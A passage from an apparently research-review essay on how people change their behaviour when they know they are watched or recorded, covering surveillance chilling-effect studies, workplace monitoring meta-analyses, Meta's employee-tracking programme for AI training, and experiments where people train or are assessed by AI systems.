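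Karpa found no detectable effect from the assurance of privacy. Refusals were 0.3 points higher with the assurance than without it, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.5 points. Nearly a third of people declined to answer, so a convincing promise could have reduced refusals substantially. Karpa suggests loss aversion as an explanation, meaning that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it, but acknowledges that the assurance may have been less striking than the warning.

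Participants may also not have believed the sentence about encryption. The polling company paid them through their phone numbers, and Kazakhstan requires everyone to register a SIM card with an identity document. Anyone who noticed this had good reason to be sceptical.

Karpa concludes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. That goes too far, because the experiment tested a written promise, not a tool. In the Hong Kong survey, by contrast, people who managed their privacy carefully tended to be more politically engaged. The experiment's result gives companies that make assistants reason to be wary of relying on reassuring text. A user who already suspects that his employer reads his chats may still suspect it after reading a denial on a settings page.

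### Cookies, phone microphones and privacy lessons

Companies' announcements of data collection are usually more mundane than a government threat. In *Cookies and content moderation* (2023), the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 540 Americans different versions of an online privacy policy. Some versions mentioned cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, and others mentioned content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies made people more reluctant to express themselves politically. In an article for The Conversation, Stoycheff wrote that cookie notices also reduced people's stated desire to search for information and to go against the status quo.

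Stoycheff also gave some people a national security justification for the cookies or the moderation. The justification reduced some of their fear but did not reduce the chilling effect. If fear alone caused the chilling effect, less fear should have meant a weaker effect, so this is modest support for Penney's view that something besides fear of harm contributes to it.

People's reactions also depend on how a company gathers their data. In *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, Strycharz and Segijn (2024) ran an experiment with 536 people to compare online profiling with watermarking, in which a phone picks up an inaudible signal in a broadcast and so reveals what its owner is watching. Watermarking caused most of the chilling effect, which was also more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. People apparently find a device that seems to listen harder to ignore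 than a profile built from clicks. Similarly, an assistant that records the screen might make people more careful than one that saves short notes, even if the notes contain more sensitive facts.

A reminder and an explanation can have different effects. In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave privacy lessons to some of 500 Austrian students, most of them women. Some lessons covered facts about data collection and others covered how to protect oneself. The study used browser histories, which record where people went online, not just what they said they would do. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, none of the lessons significantly changed behaviour, and the students who learned facts reported smaller chilling effects over time.

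This null result deserves some weight because the experiment had the most direct evidence of everyday browsing, but it doesn't contradict the Swiss findings. A calm lesson may replace vague worries with a more accurate idea of the risk, while a news story about women deleting their apps suggests that the risk is serious. Companies may therefore have little to fear from explaining clearly what an assistant stores, at least if the explanation is reassuring and true.

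### Why surveys give much larger numbers

Holding back looks far more common when researchers ask people about it directly than the increase of three percentage points in refusals would suggest. In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, reported in *Coping Practices Related to Algorithmic Selection in Switzerland* (Latzer, Festic and Kappeler, 2020), 46% said they do not always voice their opinions online because the data traces could harm them, 41% said they are cautious because they believe they are under constant surveillance, and 36% said they try to avoid attracting attention. Festic and colleagues put the share of people who hold back at 20 to 45%, depending on the behaviour.

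Much of the gap arises because a survey can count everyone who ever holds back, while an experiment averages over occasions. Someone who holds back once a month and someone who never speaks freely can both say that they don't always voice their opinions. If 46% of people withheld one answer in fourteen because of surveillance, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about 3 points.

The experiments also measure the effect of one more reminder on people who have already had many. A woman who stopped discussing her health online years ago will stay silent whether she reads an ordinary article or one about surveillance. She would count as holding back in a survey but add nothing to the effect measured in an experiment. To measure the full effect of surveillance on communication, researchers would need a comparison group who believed that nobody collected their data, and such people are hard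 to find. The experiments therefore probably underestimate that effect.

Survey figures have the opposite fault. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a survey of 898 participants in the Swiss experiment, taken after it ended. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), participants' ratings of how often they held back averaged 3.04 for expressing opinions, 3.19 for sharing personal information and 2.44 for searching. Just before answering, they had read that online surveillance deters some people from doing these things. The researchers chose this wording to make holding back easier to admit, but it also gives people who keep quiet for other reasons a respectable explanation.

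Many people have other reasons for staying silent online. Half of the participants said they felt no need at all to express opinions there. Someone like that can sincerely agree that surveillance discourages him from posting, even though he would be just as silent without it. Daoust-Braun and colleagues also found that people who more often noticed surveillance reported holding back only slightly more.

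Answers about imagined situations need even more caution, because people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney asked people how they would respond to various kinds of surveillance and legal threat. Some expected to become more careful even if someone else in their social network received the legal notice, which is a plausible way for fear to spread.

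The surveys cover responses that the experiments largely leave out. Latzer and colleagues found that 17% of Swiss users frequently or always try to influence what they see online through how they behave there, and that 7% frequently or always use accounts with false information about themselves. These people still produce data, so an experiment that counts only refusals and discomfort would miss how they change what is recorded about them.

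### How large an effect to expect

Of the Swiss measures, searching for information is the closest to asking an assistant a question. It is also the behaviour people are least willing to give up. 87% of Daoust-Braun and colleagues' participants reported a strong need to search for information online, while fewer than 8% reported a strong need to express opinions or share personal details. A single memory notice should therefore change the average person's willingness to ask by a few percentage points at most, so someone who gets short of breath on the stairs will usually still ask about it.

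The effect can be larger where people have more to lose. Karpa found almost no effect among people who used only domestic media but a 6-point effect among those who followed foreign media, so an average can hide large differences between groups. The evidence that sensitive subjects produce larger effects also comes mainly from Kazakhstan, since Festic and colleagues found no clear differences between their topics, nearly all of which were sensitive to some degree.

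People's fear of a government may not predict their fear of a company, either. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) reports a survey of 415 people in which corporate and government surveillance led people to hold back in partly different ways. An employee who thinks his manager can export his chats might resemble Karpa's respondents more than the Swiss ones, because he knows who would read them and what that person could do to him.

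## Workplace studies: how monitored employees behave

An employer who reads a record of someone's work can also promote, discipline or dismiss that person, so employees have strong reasons to change what the record contains. Researchers can often count what employees produce, which lets them test whether observation changes the work itself and not just how people say they feel about it.

### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

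In 1924 the US National Research Council began an experiment at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, to find out whether better lighting made people work faster. Engineers varied the lighting in three departments, where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much they produced. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, so the workers seemed to be responding to the attention. Social scientists came to use the term "Hawthorne effect" for any change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is part of a study.

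Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the lighting data, which scholars had long believed lost, to archives in Milwaukee and Boston and found that the textbook story was wrong. The plant changed its lights on Sundays, when nobody was working, so people first worked under the new lighting on Mondays. Output rose sharply from Saturday to Monday after these changes, but it rose just as much when the lighting stayed the same, because people produced very little on Saturdays.

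The slower changes are also less impressive than they seem. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, while output per worker across the whole plant was growing by about 1.4% a year. Output in the rooms then fell when the experiment paused for the summer. But in the second round, when the engineers changed the lights in only one room, output rose substantially in the other two as well. Output in all three rooms fell again the following summer. Workers at Hawthorne seem to have slowed down in summer whether or not an experiment was running.

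A weaker effect may still have existed. Levitt and List found, in one version of their analysis, that output was 3–4% higher during experiments than before them. Output also responded more to lighting changes the engineers made than to natural changes in daylight.

A later paper, *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, covered 19 studies designed to measure the effect of taking part in research. Most found some evidence of an effect, but the studies differed too much to estimate its size or determine when it occurs. Telling people they are being recorded therefore doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently.

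### Little change in average performance

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse what employees do at work. The usual economic case for it comes from agency theory. An employer can't specify every detail of a job in a contract, and an employee may do only enough to keep the salary. Monitoring lets the employer notice this, so in theory monitored employees should work harder.

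The largest test of this prediction is *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, which Daniel Ravid and colleagues published in *Personnel Psychology*. It combines results from 94 independent samples with 23,461 people. Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although employees had more positive attitudes when employers were open about it and made it less invasive.

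Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with Ravid's. They report their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | All studies (95% interval) | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
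| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Only one study | Not calculated separately |

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time.

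Laboratory studies found no relationship between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a relationship of 0.16. One of the laboratory studies had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from working under surveillance for years. Experiments that remind people about data collection only once may have the same weakness. But the field studies in this table mostly compare workplaces that already differed, so some of the extra stress may come from the kinds of jobs that employers choose to monitor.

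How employers use the recordings also seems to matter. Siegel and colleagues found that when the monitoring system gave employees feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, neither correlation differed clearly from zero. Feedback reminds employees that they are being monitored, much as an assistant's mention of an old conversation reminds users that it keeps a record. The comparison is imperfect because feedback at work is often critical, whereas an assistant usually brings up an old remark to help.

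Monitoring can still improve what it measures. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call quality was better among employees whose employer assessed them more often. In an eight-month field experiment, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) told airline captains that the airline was tracking their fuel efficiency, and the captains used fuel more efficiently, especially when they also had targets. Both results concern a behaviour that employees could easily identify and control. Someone whose job involves many tasks may improve the one that the employer measures and neglect the others, which would leave overall performance unchanged.

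### Why employees think they are being recorded

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the largest meta-analysis, gives more detail on employers' reasons for monitoring. It used 73 samples and found a small positive relationship between monitoring and performance of the main tasks of a job. The larger published version did not find this relationship, so the earlier version's breakdown by purpose warrants some caution.

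Siegel and colleagues found no clear evidence that the link between monitoring and task performance depended on why employers monitored people. The correlation was 0.08 when employers did so to judge performance or prevent losses, 0.20 when they did so for safety, legal or administrative reasons, and −0.05 when they gave no reason, but the margins of error overlap. The evidence that attitudes differed by purpose was a little stronger. People disliked monitoring that their employer used to judge them, with a correlation of −0.20, but were roughly neutral about administrative monitoring.

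In this scheme, recording employees to understand how they do a job counts as administrative. Recording them to train an AI model would probably count as administrative too, as long as the employees believe the employer will use the data for nothing else.

Ravid and colleagues treat tracking someone's private thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive kind of monitoring, ahead of tracking location or typing speed. Chat logs often contain private thoughts, which makes an assistant's records harder to classify as harmless. An employer that collects chats to find out which software features are popular might consider this routine administration, but an employee who has asked the assistant how to cope with a difficult manager would not.

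The claim that monitoring causes stress whatever its purpose also rests on incomplete evidence. In the 2020 version, no study of monitoring meant to help employees learn had measured stress. Employees may find this kind of monitoring less stressful than monitoring meant to check up on them, but it was impossible to tell from those data.

### A curtain around the production line

Monitoring could change how people work even if its average effect on performance is near zero. People might produce the same amount by a different method, or one group might improve while another gets worse. Anyone who wants to learn from a record of how people work needs to know about such changes.

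In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein reported a change of this sort at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers had a clear view of the production lines. He arranged for three Chinese-born students to work on the lines without telling the other workers that they were researchers. The students found that experienced workers had invented faster ways to do their jobs and taught them to newcomers, but everyone went back to the official method when a manager approached. They hid the improvements because that seemed easier than explaining them to someone who might punish a departure from the rules.

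One worker remarked that they could get more done if the factory hung a curtain around the line, and Bernstein tested the idea. He curtained off four of the 32 lines, chosen at random, and compared their output with the other lines' over several months. The number of defect-free units per hour rose by 10–15% on the curtained lines. Workers behind the curtains experimented more openly, shared what they learned and swapped roles when somebody fell behind.

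The factory still counted every unit the hidden lines produced, but managers could no longer see how the workers made them. This distinction matters for AI assistants because a finished report reveals little about how an employee wrote it, while the chat behind it may include basic questions, bad ideas and a shortcut the company hasn't approved. The employee might be happy for a manager to read the report but not the chat.

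Bernstein's experiment covered only four lines, all in one factory with strict rules. The curtains also protected workers from interruptions, which could account for some of the gain. The workers knew something unusual was happening, so part of the gain could also be a Hawthorne effect, although the novelty would probably wear off over several months. Hiding is a more convincing explanation than it would be from the output figures alone, because the students saw workers do it.

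A machine trained on video of the open factory floor would have learned the official method, which was slower than the workers' own. More video would not have helped, because the workers switched to it whenever they thought a manager could see them. This is the clearest workplace example of observation making a record misleading about what people know and prefer. But these workers had something useful to hide, unlike many employees who use an assistant to tidy up their emails.

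### Breaking rules and resisting algorithms

Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored employees, although monitoring is supposed to prevent it. Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules in ways that harm it or the people in it, such as wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague. Nearly all of the evidence comes from field studies that compared existing groups, and employers may install monitoring because their staff already break rules.

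In *Stripped of Agency*, first published in 2021, Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to admit taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. The researchers then gave about 200 other people a series of tasks and told half of them that they would be electronically monitored. Both groups had a chance to cheat, and the people who expected monitoring cheated more.

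Thiel and colleagues argue that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. If someone else is in charge of catching bad behaviour, an employee may stop asking whether it is wrong. The effect was weaker among people who felt their organisation treated them fairly. Alternatively, employees may see monitoring as an insult and try to get even. The fairness result also fits this explanation, though revenge is a less natural explanation for cheating in a short study run by strangers.

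Unlike Penney's theory of chilling effects, neither account predicts careful conformity. Employees who believe that the company's software will block any unacceptable prompt might type whatever they like and rely on the software to filter it. Their chats would then be less cautious than those of people who thought nobody was checking. This is speculation, because Thiel's participants were not using assistants, but it is a reason not to assume that observation always makes people behave better.

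Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) tested whether people respond differently to monitoring by an algorithm than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* reports four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In the second and third, participants generated ideas while either a person or a supposed AI system monitored them. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them criticised the surveillance more and performed worse.

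In the other two experiments, participants recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them, or imagined working in a call centre. They reported a stronger intention to resist when the observer was an algorithm. In the call centre scenario, describing the algorithm as a way to help employees develop rather than to evaluate them reduced both the intention to resist and the sense of lost autonomy.

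These results count against the idea that people relax when no human is watching. But the systems were there to judge people, as are the AI tools that assess job applicants, while an assistant that remembers a user's dietary needs has a different purpose. The fourth experiment suggests that being judged causes much of the negative effects. The comparison with human monitors also doesn't show how the participants would have done with no monitor.

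### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta began recording its employees to train AI models. The programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), is relevant to AI assistants because its stated purpose was to learn from people, not to rate them.

Meta announced MCI in an internal memo that Reuters obtained. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that software on US employees' work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a designated list of apps and websites. Meta wanted to train AI agents to carry out office tasks, and its models still struggled with simple things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In the memo, Meta told staff they could help just by doing their daily work. It promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data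 for anything else.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that when someone asked how to opt out of the programme, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could do so on a company laptop. Meta did not run the programme in Europe, where privacy and labour laws are stricter. It said it would not use MCI data in performance reviews, but in the same week it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Even employees who believed the promise about reviews therefore had reason to wonder whether they were training their replacements.

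In May, protest flyers in several US offices called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and a drive to unionise was under way in the UK, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against MCI. In its text, which reasonableklout shared as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, they objected that Meta was taking the data without consent, that it would inevitably collect health information and social security numbers, and that executives could opt out when others could not.

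In leaked audio of a company meeting, quoted in *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the use of employees, saying that models learn from watching "really smart people do things". Meta eased the monitoring in June by letting staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time or request a full exemption, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta eases monitoring of employees’ computer use after fierce backlash from staff* (2026).

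Later that month Meta halted the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) lists private conversations, transcriptions and information about performance among the exposed material. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed any of it improperly. But the safeguards had failed within two months of the launch, and that matters more to anyone deciding how much to trust a promise about stored data.

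MCI was still on hold in mid-September. Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

All this is good evidence that employees objected, but not that they worked differently while the software was running, since people can sign a petition and still work as usual. The petition contains no claim that their work changed, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of how Meta's staff used their computers before and after April. There also appears to be no field study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how people's work changed when they learned that an AI model would train on it.

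Meta could partly check whether its employees changed their behavior. It has no MCI recordings from before the launch, but it may have ordinary logs from some of the same apps, which could show whether people moved certain tasks elsewhere once recording began. A staggered launch, with randomly chosen teams starting a few weeks later than others, would have allowed a clean comparison.

Some distortion in the data was likely regardless of how employees felt about being recorded, because Meta encouraged it. Platformer reports that when staff worried the software would capture personal information from Gmail, Bosworth suggested they avoid checking personal email on their work computers. Employees could also pause the recording, for example to schedule a personal appointment, so fewer such tasks would end up in the data.

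How much this harms a model depends on what Meta wants it to learn. An agent that needs only basic computer skills would lose very little, because people use a dropdown menu in much the same way whether they are booking a medical appointment or a meeting room, and mouse movements are hard to fake all day. An agent meant to handle private errands would have fewer examples of the work people most want done discreetly. People can much more easily change which tools they use or whether they take unofficial shortcuts, and Bernstein's factory workers hid those choices.

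### How far the comparison with assistants goes

The strongest workplace results depend on conditions that many users of assistants don't face. Bernstein's workers could get into trouble for using a better method, and they couldn't easily change jobs. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's memory can turn it off, switch to another assistant or use a search engine. The company that runs a consumer assistant can't discipline its users, and it generally wants them to get a good answer. We should therefore expect people to hide less from a personal assistant than from a manager, and to hide embarrassing subjects more than rule-breaking.

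Consumers can easily take a question elsewhere, which makes their behavior harder to study than that of monitored employees. Employees usually have to keep working under observation, so their employer has a record of what they do, even if that record is misleading. When uneasy consumers go elsewhere with a question, the assistant's company has no record of it.

Assistants supplied by an employer help the person who uses them, which gives employees a reason to be frank that a keystroke logger does not. But the employer can often read the chats, and it decides who gets promoted. Employees might therefore polish their prompts or avoid questions that reveal how little they know about a part of their job. They might also keep a personal account for awkward questions. An employee who gets breathless on the stairs, for example, might well ask about it there rather than tell the company's Copilot.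 The work account would then make employees look more competent and healthier than they are.

The effect should vary with what employees believe about the employer's intentions. People seem to tolerate monitoring better when it is open, limited and meant to help them, so employees may write more frankly if the organisation tells them exactly who can read their chats and never uses those chats to assess anyone. Meta's experience suggests that it is hard to convince employees of such assurances during layoffs. Most of the evidence on openness also concerns how employees feel about monitoring, and those who feel better about it won't necessarily share more of what they know in their chats.

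## Experiments in which people know an AI is learning from them or judging them

The workers in Bernstein's factory hid their shortcuts from managers who could punish them. An AI that learns from people's choices can't punish them, but they may still care what it learns. Since 2023, researchers have tested this with a bargaining game and a music player. In other experiments, people believe an AI is assessing them for a job or a college place, so they have good reason to try to impress it but little reason to teach it anything.

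### Paying to teach an AI fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money and punishes the proposer.

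Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game to test whether people would give up money to influence an AI. Their online participants played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with a human partner and 12 with an AI. In each round the partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

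The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers. The gap was modest, at about 0.36 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistics. Both groups accepted fair offers about equally often, so the training group wasn't just rejecting more offers of every kind. It made no detectable difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

Self-interest could explain this result, because a fairer AI would make better offers in the follow-up session, where the bonus was three times as large. The researchers ran a second experiment with an extra group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The group training an AI for its own follow-up session also rejected more than the control group, by about 0.6, and the difference between the two training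 groups was not statistically significant. The prospect of a personal benefit seems to have had little or no additional effect. But as Treiman and colleagues point out, participants may have hoped that strangers were also training a fairer AI for them.

Both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers this time, mainly because they rejected $4 offers more often. That didn't happen in the first experiment, but it makes sense for people who want an AI to split money evenly, since $4 out of $10 is less than half.

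Teaching the AI cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer put 15 cents at risk, and someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so many fewer people might teach an AI fairness if it cost them a day's pay. The low stakes matter less when teaching an assistant takes only a second, as with a thumbs-down, but more when a man is deciding whether to ask about his breathing, because he could miss a diagnosis by staying silent.

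The reminders are a bigger problem. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and the control group saw neither. The picture might have made people feel watched, which may have made them want to look principled even if they had no wish to teach the AI. A better control group would have seen the same picture with a message that the researchers were recording choices only for their own analysis. Without such a group, it is unclear whether people were deliberately teaching the AI or reacting to being observed in some other way.

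### Habit, reflex or lesson

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their choices to make the AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit directly. When the researchers invited them to play once more and told them that their choices would not train an AI this time, those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit.

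This counts against the idea that people were deliberately teaching, because they had no reason to continue once the AI stopped learning. A habit also seems unlikely to form in a game that took six minutes in the 2023 version. Participants may instead have decided in the first session what they thought was a fair offer, then stuck to it for consistency. Some may not have believed that the training had stopped. A longer second session could help distinguish a habit from a settled opinion about fairness, because only the habit should fade over enough further rounds.

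Whatever the cause, the result suggests that a company can't restore people's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that it has stopped training on their data. People who have spent months choosing their words carefully because a system learns from them may keep doing so after they turn that learning off.

The researchers did not ask participants why they made their choices. Wouter Kool, a co-author, told the university that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

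*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by reversing the AI's role. In the earlier experiments, rejecting a low offer was both fair and potentially profitable, because it taught the AI to offer more. In the three 2025 experiments, people instead trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. Anyone who expects to bargain with such an AI does better if it accepts low offers. A participant who thought only about money would therefore accept every unfair offer, both to receive the small payment and to teach the AI to accept low offers.

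Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

The finding is good evidence against profit as the main motive. It is weaker evidence for intuition, because someone who thought hard and decided that an AI ought to refuse bad deals would make the same choices as someone who rejected unfair offers without thinking. Researchers could learn more by asking participants for their reasons, or by making some of them decide under time pressure.

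### Few people read the notice

All those participants almost certainly knew that an AI was learning from them. Most people who use an assistant aren't reminded of this, and may have clicked through a consent screen months ago.

In the first of two experiments in *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) varied whether people could opt in to AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often.

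The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long on each, and their behaviour changed to a similar degree. Companies therefore may not inform people much better by writing longer notices.

Given these findings, we should expect far fewer users to teach an assistant because of its training policy. If most people skip the details and behave normally, the average effect will be much smaller than in an experiment that reminds everyone in every round. But the comparison between readers and non-readers isn't fully random, because participants chose whether to read. People who choose to find out what will happen to strangers may be stricter about fairness in general, and might have rejected more offers even without reading.

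The result also applies better to training than to memory. When an assistant mentions old conversations, even people who never read a privacy notice can tell that it remembers them, but they can't tell from this that anyone is training a model.

People with more to lose than a few cents may respond more strongly. Someone who makes a living from photographs has a commercial reason to withhold them that a participant in a six-minute game lacks. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies contributors to the image site Unsplash whose work became training data for commercial AI. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes the research as a sign that creators may change their behaviour when AI trains on their work.

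### Why memory gives people more reason to teach

An ultimatum game is soon over, but a music service can go on learning about a listener for years. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, set out how this should affect behaviour and then tested it. In their model, a naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is best at that moment:

choose *B*ₜ to maximise *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

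*Z*ₜ is the song or video that the service recommends at step *t*, *B*ₜ is what the user does with it, and *U* is how much the user gets out of it. A strategic user looks ahead and tries to maximise the expected total over all *T* steps:

*U*(*Z*₁, *B*₁) + *U*(*Z*₂, *B*₂) + … + *U*(*Z*_T, *B*_T)

The user's current choice can change this total because it affects later recommendations, or at least the user believes it does. Suppose a man would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but thinks that watching it will make his next ten recommendations cat videos, also worth 1 each. If he skips it, he expects ten varied videos worth 2 each. He therefore expects 1 + 10 = 11 units from watching and 0 + 20 = 20 from skipping, so he skips a video he would have liked. If the service showed him only this video and kept no record of his choice, he would watch it.

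Researchers can test two of the model's predictions without knowing anyone's true tastes. A strategic user, unlike a naive one, will change his behavior depending on what he thinks the system tracks and on how long he expects what it learns to matter.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant with memory, because correcting its tone in the last message of a chat might improve hundreds of later answers.

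Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, which kept the songs themselves from causing any differences between the groups.

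People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought it tracked their listening time. People given no new information fell between the two, which suggests that people already assume such systems count likes.

The prospect of personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to get through more songs and give the algorithm more information. People who used music recommendation services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for everyone else. This fits the model, because regular users probably have more to gain from good recommendations.

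Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that when people expected recommendations, they also clicked more on parts of the player that the instructions never mentioned, such as the pause button, and that those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, although nobody had asked them to. This is a reasonable defence, but one result doesn't fit the model well. Under the model, information about the algorithm should matter most to people who expect it to choose songs for them, but the researchers found no clear sign that it did.

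People who expected no recommendations may have wanted to help the researchers learn what the public likes, much as participants in the ultimatum game trained an AI for strangers. They may also have followed their Spotify habits, or treated the description of the algorithm as an instruction.

Nearly half of the participants said in a survey afterwards that they try to influence algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like to avoid seeing too much of them. Others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods. The survey question gave examples of "talking" to an algorithm and "hiding" things from it, which may have prompted some people to say yes. Many may also do these things only occasionally, since far fewer people in Latzer and colleagues' Swiss survey said they do so frequently.

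### Trying to impress an AI

Unlike people who teach an AI, who want to change it, people assessed by an AI usually have to guess its standards and accept them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people emphasise their analytical side and play down their emotions and intuition when they believe that an AI, and not a person, is assessing them.

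The table gives results from five of the studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and *r* is a correlation.

| Setting | People | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for real work on the website Upwork | 278 | 4.41 out of 7 | 4.02 | *d* = 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 6.00 out of 7 | 5.59 | *d* = 0.44 |
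| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 2.54 (lower is more analytical) | 3.00 | *d* = 0.30 |
| Assessment repeated at least four days later (scores from the first round) | 1,138 | 5.85 out of 7 | 5.60 | *d* = 0.26 |
| Real application to join a research pool | 1,789 | Median of 16 (lower is more analytical) | 18 | *r* = 0.11 |

These effects are small to moderate. The largest in the table, a *d* of 0.44, means that a randomly chosen person facing an AI would describe a more analytical approach than a randomly chosen person facing a human about 62% of the time.

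The research pool study is the most realistic of the controlled experiments, because participants' answers determined whether they were admitted to the pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, so scores ran from 10, if all four came first, to 26, if all four came last. The Upwork study involved real freelancers, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

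The repeated assessment included a third group, who described themselves with no mention of any assessment. They scored 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. People seem to have adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, which is sensible for a comparison, although people may flatter themselves in any survey.

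The researchers also calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under an AI assessor but not under a human one. This figure is not a reliable forecast for real hiring. A small shift in scores moves many people across a cut-off so close to the average, and some would have crossed it anyway because people rarely give identical answers twice. Other cut-offs produced a similar pattern.

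People adjusted their behaviour because of what they thought an AI values. In the college study, participants rated how much the assessor would care about analytical attributes at 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a gap of 1.23 standard deviations. That gap alone doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, so Goergen and colleagues tried to change that belief in two more experiments.

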